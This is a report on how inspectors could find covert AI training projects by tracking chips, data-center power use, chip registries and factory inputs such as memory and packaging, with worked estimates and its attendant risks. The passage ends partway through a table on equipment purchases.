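# Tracing chips, factories and power to find hidden AI projects, and the risk of a surveillance state

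## What a hidden AI project needs and what traces it leaves

A covert AI project is AI development that its owner hides from a government or an inspectorate entitled to know of it. Several groups have drafted international agreements that would cap, license or halt the training of the most powerful AI systems, because they fear accidents, misuse or a military race. No such treaty is in force, but governments already restrict the sale of AI hardware, and some impose duties on developers whose models exceed a set amount of computing. Under any of these rules, somebody will be tempted to cheat, and states will hesitate to bind themselves if a rival can cheat undetected. The main reason to expect that inspectors could catch a cheat is that a leading AI system requires thousands of specialised chips, a large building to hold them, as much electricity as a town uses, and skilled staff, and an outsider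 can look for signs of each.

### Chips, data centers and training runs

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, and the computing power it supplies is commonly called "compute". Other AI chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022 at about $34,000. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025.

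Owners gather the chips in data centers. In its public catalogue, Epoch AI counts a building or cluster of nearby buildings as one AI data center if it has a common owner or operator and runs hardware specialised for AI. Fast network links let thousands of chips work on one job, and cooling equipment removes their heat.

Treaty drafters are most concerned about training runs. A modern AI model is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers called weights. During training, chips repeatedly pass text, images or other data through the network, and the training program adjusts the weights a little each time to improve the output. A large run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months and produces a file of weights. Running one copy of the finished model takes far fewer chips, perhaps a few dozen according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial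 Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Methods that look for large stocks of chips are therefore much better suited to finding a model's training than its later use.

The unit for all this is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Engineers give a chip's speed in FLOP per second and the size of a training run in total FLOP. The two connect simply:

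total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × seconds × utilisation

An H100 can in theory perform 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The share of this speed that a chip reaches in practice is called utilisation. At 35 percent utilisation, 100,000 H100s running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the same result that the industry analysts at SemiAnalysis reach. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

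Many proposed rules set a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which they require reporting, permission or a halt. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) collected the thresholds in current treaty proposals and found that outright bans start anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. At the utilisation just assumed, 10,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under two days but would need four and a half years to reach 10²⁷. The threshold therefore determines how small a project inspectors must be able to find.

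Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert stocks of different chips into H100-equivalents. They divide each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiply by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which uses this unit, warns that it is based on specifications and that real performance can differ.

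### From chips to megawatts

An H100 alone draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw up to 7 megawatts (MW). But each chip sits in a server with ordinary processors, network cards and power supplies, which also use power. Sastry and colleagues cite a figure of 10.2 kilowatts for Nvidia's eight-chip server, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips draw 12.75 MW and 100,000 draw 127.5 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten round to 1 kilowatt per chip. As a rough guide, 10,000 H100s draw about 10 MW and 100,000 draw about 130 MW, though the two figures don't scale exactly because of rounding.

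The site's metered power use would differ from both figures. SemiAnalysis estimates that the computing equipment in a 100,000-chip cluster draws about 150 MW. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 40 percent at peak, based on the ratios in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, bringing the whole site to between 180 and 210 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

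These conversions also go out of date as chips improve. The largest AI data center now known, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1,246 MW of computing equipment and holds 1.475 million H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's estimate. That is about 0.84 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with 1.5 in the SemiAnalysis cluster. A project with the newest chips could therefore do the same work on little more than half the electricity, which would make it harder to find by its power use. The largest clusters have also grown quickly. A cluster of 100,000 H100s matched the largest in the world in September 2024, according to Epoch AI, but would have only about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity today.

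An AI project leaves traces besides its electricity use, though a smaller project leaves fewer of every kind. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will cover more land than 450 soccer fields and cost $32 billion. Spending on that scale involves banks, contractors and permit offices. A data center also contains many specialised components besides its chips, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 study by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, proposes examining suppliers' public statements and private paperwork. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary by Aaron Scher and colleagues, lists researchers, data center operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors among those who would know that a site exists.

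### Why inspectors would follow the chips

Chips are one ingredient of AI among several. The others are data, algorithms (the methods and code that turn data into a model) and the talent of the people who do the work. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern because of four properties. It is detectable, since large clusters are big and hungry for power. It is excludable: whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip busy with one person's job is not available for another's. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speeds. And it comes from a concentrated supply chain, in which one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all the leading chips. They rate the alternatives on the same four properties:

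| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These are expert judgements, and individual cells are debatable, but the gap between the first column and the rest is hard to dispute. Data, code and model weights are all files. Someone can copy them in moments, at almost no cost, and the originals stay in place, so the owner may never notice. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. To monitor talent, a state would have to track its scientists and their thoughts, which would soon conflict with civil liberties.

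AI projects may be harder to detect than the high rating for detectability suggests. Sastry and colleagues concede that an owner might put a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, although they knew of no AI supercomputer hidden underground. Spreading training over many sites would also make a project harder to detect. Finding a data center does not reveal what its chips compute, because most data centers also host work unrelated to AI.

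### Three kinds of hider

How much an investigator can learn from these traces depends on who is hiding the project. A state that secretly breaks a treaty is the hardest to investigate, because it runs its own police, issues its own building permits and may own the electricity company. Foreign governments then have to rely on national technical means, which are satellites, signals intelligence and other methods that don't need the state's consent. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the methods by what they require: satellites need no permission, aircraft need access to the airspace, and analysing electricity records takes the utility's help. A state determined to cheat can refuse both the airspace access and the records.

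Inspectors inside such a country have only the powers that the treaty gives them, so its wording matters a great deal. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recounts that the International Atomic Energy Agency at first concentrated on the facilities that states had declared. It repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. States then strengthened the system with newer agreements, under which the agency takes tips from national intelligence services and can visit a suspect site with much less political difficulty. An AI treaty would need a similar power to visit sites suspected of a violation at short notice, usually called challenge inspection.

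A company that evades the law of its own country is in a far weaker position than a state that breaks a treaty. Its government can demand records from the utility, the chip seller, the builder and the bank, search the premises under a warrant, and protect employees who report what they have seen. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also suggests undercover work, in which officers pose as buyers or sellers of chips to get inside smuggling networks. Under its proposal, international inspectors would conduct fewer interviews than domestic authorities, mainly to spot-check what those authorities report. A government can also make it an offence not to report a computing cluster. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, told companies to report any cluster above 10²⁰ operations per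 second, including its location. These powers help only if the government wants to find the project, so a company with its government's quiet backing should be grouped with the treaty-breaking states.

The third case is the buyer who gets around export controls, chiefly the American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. The site may be in plain view, but satellite pictures help little because the buyer is hiding where the chips came from. Sales contracts, resellers' accounts and shipping papers are more useful. Customs records can also show roughly where chips end up. A data explorer listed on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page uses them to estimate that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. But the exporting government has authority over the seller and very little over the buyer, whose own government would have to agree to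 a visit and may want the chips. Smuggling is therefore hard to measure, and Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through the end of 2025. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, points out that a buyer may also avoid importing chips by renting them in a third country.

### How the idea developed

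The first writers on the subject were pessimistic. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, asked how controlling advanced AI would differ from controlling nuclear weapons. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) answered that nuclear weapons require rare materials and large equipment, whereas AI research could proceed with only skilled people and computers, so a treaty would demand "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of both. But from about 2010 the compute behind notable AI models doubled roughly every six months, and leading AI research moved from ordinary computers into industrial plants. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind) proposed that AI chips keep records that inspectors could use to check a training run, with supply-chain monitoring to stop anyone from amassing chips outside the system. Baker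 concluded the same year that, with enough preparation, the difficulties would be no greater than those nuclear arms control had already managed. Longer studies followed in 2025. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, catalogued possible methods and rated their feasibility. Baker and colleagues arranged theirs in six layers, including inspections for undeclared clusters, and Scher and colleagues published their draft treaty in November.

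Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight such proposals in 2026 and divided the work into three tasks: preventing the misuse of chips in declared data centers, bringing all newly made chips under monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. They judged that the proposals focused mostly on the first task. But if inspectors cannot find hidden sites, they can monitor only the compute that its owners choose to disclose.

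Verifying what a declared data center computes is a separate technical field. Searching for covert projects means tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. Good tracking makes hidden chips easier to find, because if no new chip can go missing, the only ones left to look for are those that someone failed to declare when the agreement began.

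## Counting AI chips and finding the ones that are missing

Chip accounting compares the AI chips that a country ought to have with the chips that inspectors can find there. The calculation for one year is short:

expected stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − failures and scrapping

unaccounted-for chips = expected stock − stock found

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long used the same balance for uranium and plutonium, and it calls the remainder "material unaccounted for". Baker writes that under the nonproliferation treaties, states declare how much nuclear material they hold and where. Inspectors then verify those accounts by measuring material on site, checking the layout of buildings and keeping the plants under surveillance.

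The remainder can be above zero even when nobody has taken anything. In a plant that grinds uranium into powder or dissolves it in acid, some material sticks to the pipes, and each weighing or chemical analysis has a small error. The IAEA works out how large a remainder these errors could produce, and investigates if the actual one is larger. A power reactor is easier to check because its fuel arrives in numbered assemblies. Inspectors count them, so measurement error can't explain a missing one.

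Chips are separate objects too, so inspectors could in principle count them exactly. But nobody has published a complete list of the world's AI chips, so analysts have to estimate the number from revenue, prices and trade records. For now, these estimates have margins of error like those in the powder plant's accounts.

### A worked balance

Suppose that a country starts the year with a million chips. All figures in this example are invented.

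| Entry | Chips | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,000,000 | ±10,000 |
| Plus production | 200,000 | ±2,000 |
| Plus imports | 400,000 | ±12,000 |
| Minus exports | 100,000 | ±3,000 |
| Minus failures and scrapping | 50,000 | ±10,000 |
| Expected stock | 1,450,000 | ±19,000 |
| Stock found | 1,435,000 | none |
| Unaccounted-for chips | 15,000 | ±19,000 |

If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined margin is the square root of the sum of their squares. That is about 19,000 chips, compared with 37,000 if the errors were simply added. The 15,000 unaccounted-for chips could therefore all be bookkeeping errors, or the country could be hiding as many as 34,000, enough for three clusters of 10,000. Perfect factory records would barely reduce the margin, because production contributes the least error. Inspectors would gain more from better import records,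 a more accurate opening count and stronger evidence that chips were scrapped.

The same percentage error can hide more chips as the stock grows. If the world has 20 million chips, a 1 percent error is 200,000 chips, enough for twenty clusters of 10,000. Inspectors would have to reduce the error to 0.05 percent to notice that one of those clusters was missing.

Public estimates are much less precise than that. Most of the 90 percent confidence intervals in Epoch AI's sales data span a factor of about two. The data also leave out smaller chipmakers and do not subtract retired chips. In April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for its ownership data, the group found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from a residual category, which had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent. A month earlier, the group had cut its estimate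 for Amazon's Trainium2 chip from about 2.5 million units to 1.4 million because of new disclosures from Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the sales data. An inspectorate with access to the sellers' books would not have to guess at Amazon's volumes, but it could still make a mistake like the Oracle one.

Imports and exports are a particular weakness because the sender and receiver of a shipment may report different amounts. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Such a gap, which nuclear accountants call a shipper/receiver difference, is useful evidence because a smuggler would have to falsify both countries' records to remove it.

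Timing can also make chips look missing. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers the hardware, often to a company that assembles servers, and the final owner may not have the chips running until weeks or months later. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts Nvidia's own unsold or undelivered inventory at $21 billion at the end of 2025, about 30 percent of a recent quarter's sales. If inspectors compared the chips produced by December with those installed by December, they would count all the chips in warehouses and on lorries as missing.

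### Who owns the world's AI chips

The closest thing to a public worldwide count is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which estimates how much computing power each large company holds. Koopmanschap and Barten took the totals from it. Of the 20.2 million total, 15.7 million were listed under named companies, 1.12 million under Chinese customers as a group, and the remaining 3.36 million under other owners, some of them known smaller companies and some unknown.

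Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but they are H100-equivalents. The two are easy to confuse because the number of physical chips sold by late 2025 also happened to be roughly 20 million. For particular chips, the difference is large. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip weakened to satisfy American export rules, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts these to only 0.22 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips shipped in one quarter of 2026 amounted to 2 million H100-equivalents. Inspectors would need to count physical chips, since those are what can go missing, and convert to H100-equivalents to judge what the missing ones could train.

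The 20.2 million figure is also out of date because it covers sales only through 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If the total grew at the same rate, it would reach roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and a 1 percent error would equal half a million of them.

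Epoch AI estimates how many chips each company owns by starting from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data center revenue. It divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. Discounts affect the result, because the largest customers pay 5 to 10 percent less than others and so get 3 to 6 percent more chips per dollar than the average price implies. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, disclosed 250,000 chips and 360 MW of power capacity for the end of 2024. After that it published only its power capacity, so Epoch AI estimated its later chip counts from that. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together control about two-thirds of the world's AI compute.

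Koopmanschap and Barten infer that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner, which leaves room for hidden facilities. The public data doesn't identify these owners, but most of them are probably not hiding. According to Epoch AI, most of the "other" category is Nvidia hardware. Dozens of smaller cloud companies may own most of it, alongside national AI projects and firms such as Tesla, which told investors that it had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training. A government with the power to demand sales records could identify many of these owners quickly. The 15.7 million estimate is less certain than it looks, because it assumes that Nvidia's biggest customers did not pass any of their chips on to buyers in China.

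ChinaTalk attempted a similar count for China alone. It added up legal purchases from foreign companies (about 460,000 H100-equivalents), domestic production (904,000), chips abroad that Chinese companies rent over the internet (1.03 million) and an estimate for smuggling. The total was 2.8 million, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Nick Corvino separately calculated how much compute China's AI models would need and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident only of the order of magnitude.

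The Chinese count also depends on whether a treaty counts chips by location or by user. The rented chips are in other countries, so counting by location would add them to those countries' totals and reduce China's expected stock to about 1.8 million. If the treaty counted chips by user, inspectors would need cloud companies' customer lists. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

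### From the owner to the site

Epoch AI's ownership data do not show where chips are or who uses them. A company with headquarters in one country may keep its chips in another, so knowing that Microsoft owns a chip does not tell an inspector which building to visit. If OpenAI trains a model on chips that it rents from Microsoft or Oracle, the data list those chips under the cloud company. Far less is known publicly about sites than about owners. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the sites mapped by Epoch AI held about 27 percent of the world's AI compute in July 2026, even with sites under construction included.

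Inspectors can compare the number of chips a company has bought with the number installed at its sites. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100-equivalents from Nvidia in the first three quarters of 2025, and that its largest project, in Abilene, Texas, had about 250,000 installed by September. The difference is unremarkable because Oracle has other customers and sites, but an inspector would ask for a list of those sites and check that they account for the rest. A similar comparison is the basis for an allegation against Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore. It reportedly had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had ordered from Nvidia, and the missing ones may have gone to China. Megaspeed was already known to own chips, and only a count at its sites could have revealed the shortfall.

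### How a chip registry would work

A chip registry would replace most of this inference with a record for each chip. Seven of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include a registry of chip locations. The record would begin at the factory, where the maker gives the chip a serial number, ideally tied to a secret key inside the chip so that nobody can pass off a copy as the original. In the version Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient, inspectors follow each new chip through testing and packaging until it is installed in a monitored facility.

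Every later sale or move would need a report from both the sender and the receiver, and the registry would change only when the two reports match. Scrapping requires the most care, because an owner can easily remove a working chip from the registry by reporting it as broken. If an owner of a million chips loses 30,000 a year but reports losing 40,000, it can hide 10,000 working chips, enough for a secret cluster. An inspectorate could therefore require the owner to hand over each dead chip or destroy it in front of a witness who has read the serial number.

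Arms control is a closer precedent for an AI chip registry than the tracking of nuclear material is. Baker describes treaties under which the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, told each other the number, types and locations of all the weapons each treaty limited, then checked the reports by satellite and on-site inspection. The strongest of these systems have no known major failures. But they covered far fewer objects than a chip registry would, and inspectors could not examine millions of chips one by one.

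Baker also found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. Nonproliferation inspections, for instance, at first covered only research reactors and later extended to all of a state's nuclear facilities. This is a reason to open a chip registry early, even with gaps, since each quarter of delay adds another large batch of unrecorded chips.

### Testing the registry by random inspection

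Inspectors can test a long list by checking a random part of it. They draw serial numbers and ask the owner to produce those chips. If a fraction f of the entries is false, each draw has a probability of 1 − f of turning up a genuine one, and the chance that n checks find at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the entries on a list are false, about 300 checks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false entry, almost regardless of the list's length. But if inspectors are looking for a fixed number of missing chips, such as 10,000, a longer list requires more checks because those chips make up a smaller fraction of it.

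| Chips on the list | Share false if 10,000 are missing | Checks for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 percent | 29 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 percent | 299 |
| 20,000,000 | 0.05 percent | about 6,000 |

Dividing the longest list by owner doesn't save any work. If twenty owners have a million chips each and inspectors don't know which of them is cheating, they need about 300 checks per owner, which is again 6,000 in total. That is still a modest number for an international inspectorate, and far less work than examining every chip.

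The formula assumes that the owner cannot predict which chips will be selected or move chips around to pass the checks, and that a check always exposes a false entry. If a check exposes only half of false entries, inspectors need about twice as many checks. They also have to spread the checks out. Chips sit together in servers and racks, and missing chips may well come from one place, so checking every chip in a single rack provides much less information than checking the same number across many sites.

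If 300 checks find nothing wrong, inspectors can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the entries are false, but on a list of 20 million chips, almost 200,000 could still be missing. A failed check may be due to a typing error, so inspectors would have to follow up each one before accusing anybody.

Shavit's 2023 scheme uses sampling to check what chips have been doing. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory, and the developer would keep enough records of each training run to show how the weights were produced. An inspector who retrieves a snapshot that matches no declared run has found a violation. Large training runs are easy to catch because they occupy so many chips. If a forbidden run used 10,000 of an owner's 500,000 chips, a random sample of 149 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of those chips.

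None of these samples can reveal a chip that was never on the list. Suppose a country registers a million chips, all genuine, and keeps another 50,000 in an undeclared facility. The fraction of false entries is zero, so the formula gives a zero chance of detection even if inspectors check all million registered chips. Inspectors can also pick chips they see in a data center and look up the serial numbers, but this exposes unregistered chips only at sites they already visit. The IAEA's early inspections missed undeclared sites for the same reason, and Shavit's scheme includes supply-chain monitoring to address this gap.

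### Chips sold before the counting began

The accounting balance can expose undeclared chips if the opening stock is right. Inspectors can compare registry entries with factory output for chips made after the registry opens, but someone also has to locate the millions of chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten expect states to declare most of these when they join the agreement, which leaves inspectors to search for any that the states omit.

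To test such a declaration, inspectors would need an independent estimate of what the state should have declared, built from old invoices, customs files and service records. There is less evidence for older chips. Epoch AI's sales estimates begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers, and a chip sold in 2022 may have changed hands several times since. The IAEA had a similar task in 1992, when North Korea declared its existing plutonium. Chemical analysis of samples indicated that the country had separated plutonium more times than it admitted. Chip production leaves no comparable chemical record, so inspectors would depend much more on paperwork and people's memories.

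Chips sold before the registry opened will matter less as total compute grows. If it keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, they will make up 40 percent of the total after one year, 16 percent after two and about 6 percent after three. They will also wear out, although experts disagree about how long AI hardware lasts. This would be reassuring if the worry were that a secret project would overtake the open ones, since a hidden stock that cannot grow falls behind.

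This dilution is much less reassuring under a treaty that bans training above a fixed compute threshold. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s can perform as many operations in its third year as in its first, as long as the chips survive, so it could still exceed a low threshold. A treaty that halted chip production would also end the dilution, and the chips sold before it took effect would remain the bulk of the world's stock until they failed.

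### Why track chips before searching for data centers

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centers. Chips are made in very few factories, where inspectors can record them before anyone can hide them. Once an unrecorded chip leaves the factory, it could be in any building with enough electricity, and smaller sites are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites reliably find facilities above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. A registry entry is equally informative whether the chip is in a single rack or a giant cluster.

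Koopmanschap and Barten therefore conclude that tracking, unlike searching, has no particular cluster size at which it stops working. They acknowledge that a low threshold would make theft more worthwhile, because one diverted shipment might then be enough for a violation. They considered only whether tracking is technically feasible, not whether chipmakers would open their records to inspection or states would let foreigners track their imports.

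Tracking also limits how long the search has to go on, because if every new chip is registered, each hidden cluster that inspectors find reduces the number left. Any new chips that escape the registry add to the hidden stock. If 10 million chips were made each year and 1 percent escaped, 100,000 would disappear annually, and inspectors would have to find ten clusters of 10,000 chips every year to keep the hidden stock from growing.

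## Monitoring chip factories, memory and materials

A registry can cover every new chip only if chipmakers report all of them. To check their reports, inspectors need a separate estimate of how many chips the factories could have made. They can base it on the number of parts supplied for the chips. Few companies supply those parts, so inspectors can count them in a few places.

### From lithography machine to finished chip

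Chipmaking starts with a wafer, a silicon disc 300 millimetres across. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto it with light, and other machines etch, coat and polish the surface, layer after layer. The densest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can still print circuits fine enough for AI chips by exposing the same layer several times, but this is slower and costlier.

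A chip factory, or fab, makes logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic wafers. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit next to the logic dies and feed them data. A packaging plant mounts the dies and stacks together on an interposer, a thin slice of silicon wiring. TSMC does this for nearly all leading AI chips, using a process called CoWoS. Contractors then test the packaged chips.

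| Step | Who can do it | What inspectors could count | What one chip needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML alone for EUV | Machines and the wafers they expose | A share of a wafer |
| Logic dies | Mostly TSMC | Wafers and working dies | Often two dies |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | HBM stacks | Usually four to eight stacks |
| Advanced packaging | Mostly TSMC | Interposers and packages | One package |
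| Testing | Several contractors, mostly on Advantest or Teradyne machines | Chips that pass | One pass |

The scarcest part limits how many chips of this kind a fab can finish. A fab with a million spare logic dies but no memory can't finish any.

Memory and packaging are also the most informative steps to watch, because AI dominates them. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 90 percent of the world's HBM by value and 87 percent of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, but only about 10 percent of its advanced logic. Apple alone probably uses more of TSMC's newest wafers than all four combined. HBM has few uses outside AI, so unexplained HBM would be stronger evidence of a hidden project than a few thousand unexplained logic wafers, which might well be phone chips.

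### A worked example

Suppose a fab processes 10,000 wafers for the Ascend 950, the main AI chip that Huawei is producing in 2026. Each chip has two logic dies, which Epoch AI puts at about 400 square millimetres each. Roughly 135 such dies fit on a wafer, so the 10,000 wafers hold about 1.35 million dies.

Many of the dies on a wafer will not work. The share that passes testing is called the yield, and Epoch AI gives 50 to 85 percent as typical for advanced processes. Defects are scattered over the wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one, and yield falls exponentially with area. In Epoch AI's example, a process that yields 70 percent on a phone chip of 137 square millimetres would yield 12 percent on a die of 800 square millimetres. On a die of 400 square millimetres, the same process would yield about 35 percent. Packaging causes further losses, and when a package fails, its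 dies and memory are usually lost too. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of Huawei's packages succeed, compared with 95 percent or more on TSMC's mature lines.

finished chips = wafers × dies per wafer × logic yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per chip

| Logic yield | Working dies | Chips at 80 percent packaging yield | Chips at 95 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 percent | 473,000 | 189,000 | 224,000 |
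| 50 percent | 675,000 | 270,000 | 321,000 |
| 85 percent | 1,148,000 | 459,000 | 545,000 |

An inspector who knows the exact number of wafers but neither yield is left with a nearly threefold range, from 189,000 to 545,000 chips.

Memory deliveries narrow the estimate of finished chips. The HBM version of the Ascend 950 has four memory stacks, so if the packaging plant received 1.2 million stacks, it could attempt 300,000 chips and finish between 240,000 and 285,000. The true figure must therefore lie between 189,000 and 285,000. If the logic yield was 85 percent, about 550,000 working dies would be left over, and inspectors should ask to see them. Such a reserve, known as a die bank, can be made into finished chips as soon as more memory arrives.

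Yield is also the figure that gives a dishonest producer the most scope to hide chips. A fab that reported a yield of 50 percent but achieved 85 could hide over 470,000 dies without misstating its wafer count. To detect this, inspectors would need the testing machines' records and a witnessed count of the rejected dies.

The calculation can also estimate the wafers and memory needed for a cluster of a given size. An Ascend 950 is about half as fast as an H100, so a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 20,000 of them. At the lower yields, making those chips would take about 1,060 wafers and 100,000 memory stacks.

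### How much outsiders can already see

Nobody outside the industry has the factory records, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) presents estimates based on company accounts and analysts' reports. To estimate how many logic wafers TSMC produces, Epoch AI divides the company's revenue from each process by the price of a wafer. TSMC earned about $8 billion from its 3-nanometre process in the last quarter of 2025, which at $20,000 a wafer implies about 400,000 wafers. Epoch AI's price range of $17,000 to $22,000 gives between 364,000 and 471,000. SemiAnalysis independently estimated 385,000.

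Memory data have already shown one large stockpile. In the last quarter of 2024, more than a third of the world's HBM, worth about $2.65 billion, did not go to the four American designers. That share fell to 15 percent in the next quarter. Chinese companies had been buying heavily before American export controls took effect, and SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to them in December alone. Epoch AI cautions that the HBM not attributed to the four designers also includes smaller designers' purchases, unused supply and errors in its own model.

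A single hidden cluster would be too small to notice in sales figures for the whole high-bandwidth memory (HBM) market. Its 100,000 stacks would cost about $36 million at $15 per gigabyte, or 0.3 percent of one quarter's HBM market in late 2025. Inspectors would have to count stacks at the memory makers' loading docks to notice a gap that small.

Monitoring chip factories would also require knowing who the customers really are. According to Epoch AI, Huawei obtained about $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through another company, Sophgo, despite export controls. TSMC could have counted those wafers correctly and still recorded the wrong owner.

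### China's output and its memory shortage

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. They amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. The estimate comes from adding up the memory:

| Source of memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| LPDDR, a slower and more common type | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled foreign HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
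| Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Epoch AI's stockpile estimate shows how such an account works. It starts from 13 million memory stacks in China at the end of 2024 and attributes 80 percent of them, or 10.4 million, to Huawei. Chips that Huawei had already built would have used about 7.6 million, including packaging losses. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 of the older Ascend 910C chips, which use eight stacks each. Because some chips made in 2025 used smuggled memory, the stockpile had enough left for another 150,000.

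Counting wafers alone would give a much higher estimate. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecasts that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, will have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. If a third of that went to the Ascend 950, even the lower yields in the worked example would give about 4.5 million chips a year, three times Epoch AI's estimate. Counting only HBM would be just as misleading, because half of Huawei's chips this year use LPDDR. Those chips have less memory bandwidth and are poorly suited to some work, but a memory count sets a firm upper limit on chip production only if it includes every type of memory that designers might substitute.

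It is also unclear how much HBM China can make. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, is producing small quantities of an advanced type called HBM3E. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) puts the yield at only 20 to 30 percent. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company yet made HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping its own HBM from an unnamed source. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 may therefore be too high, or Huawei may have a supplier that outsiders don't know about. An inspectorate would have to settle this before relying on memory as a limit.

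Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 domestically made H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counted, and at least nine other designers account for the rest. ChinaTalk left out the smallest firms because they publish no specifications. Inspectors at the fabs and memory plants would find those firms' chips too, without having to know every designer's name.

### Materials and equipment that could reveal a factory

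An undeclared fab still has to buy machines and supplies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes an international register of these goods in three tiers: manufacturing and design tools, components and consumables, and packaging equipment. Suppliers would tag parts, declare transfers and submit to audits, much as American law already requires companies to trace certain minerals from conflict zones. Some purchases would reveal much more than others.

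| Purchase | Specific to advanced chips? |
|---|---|
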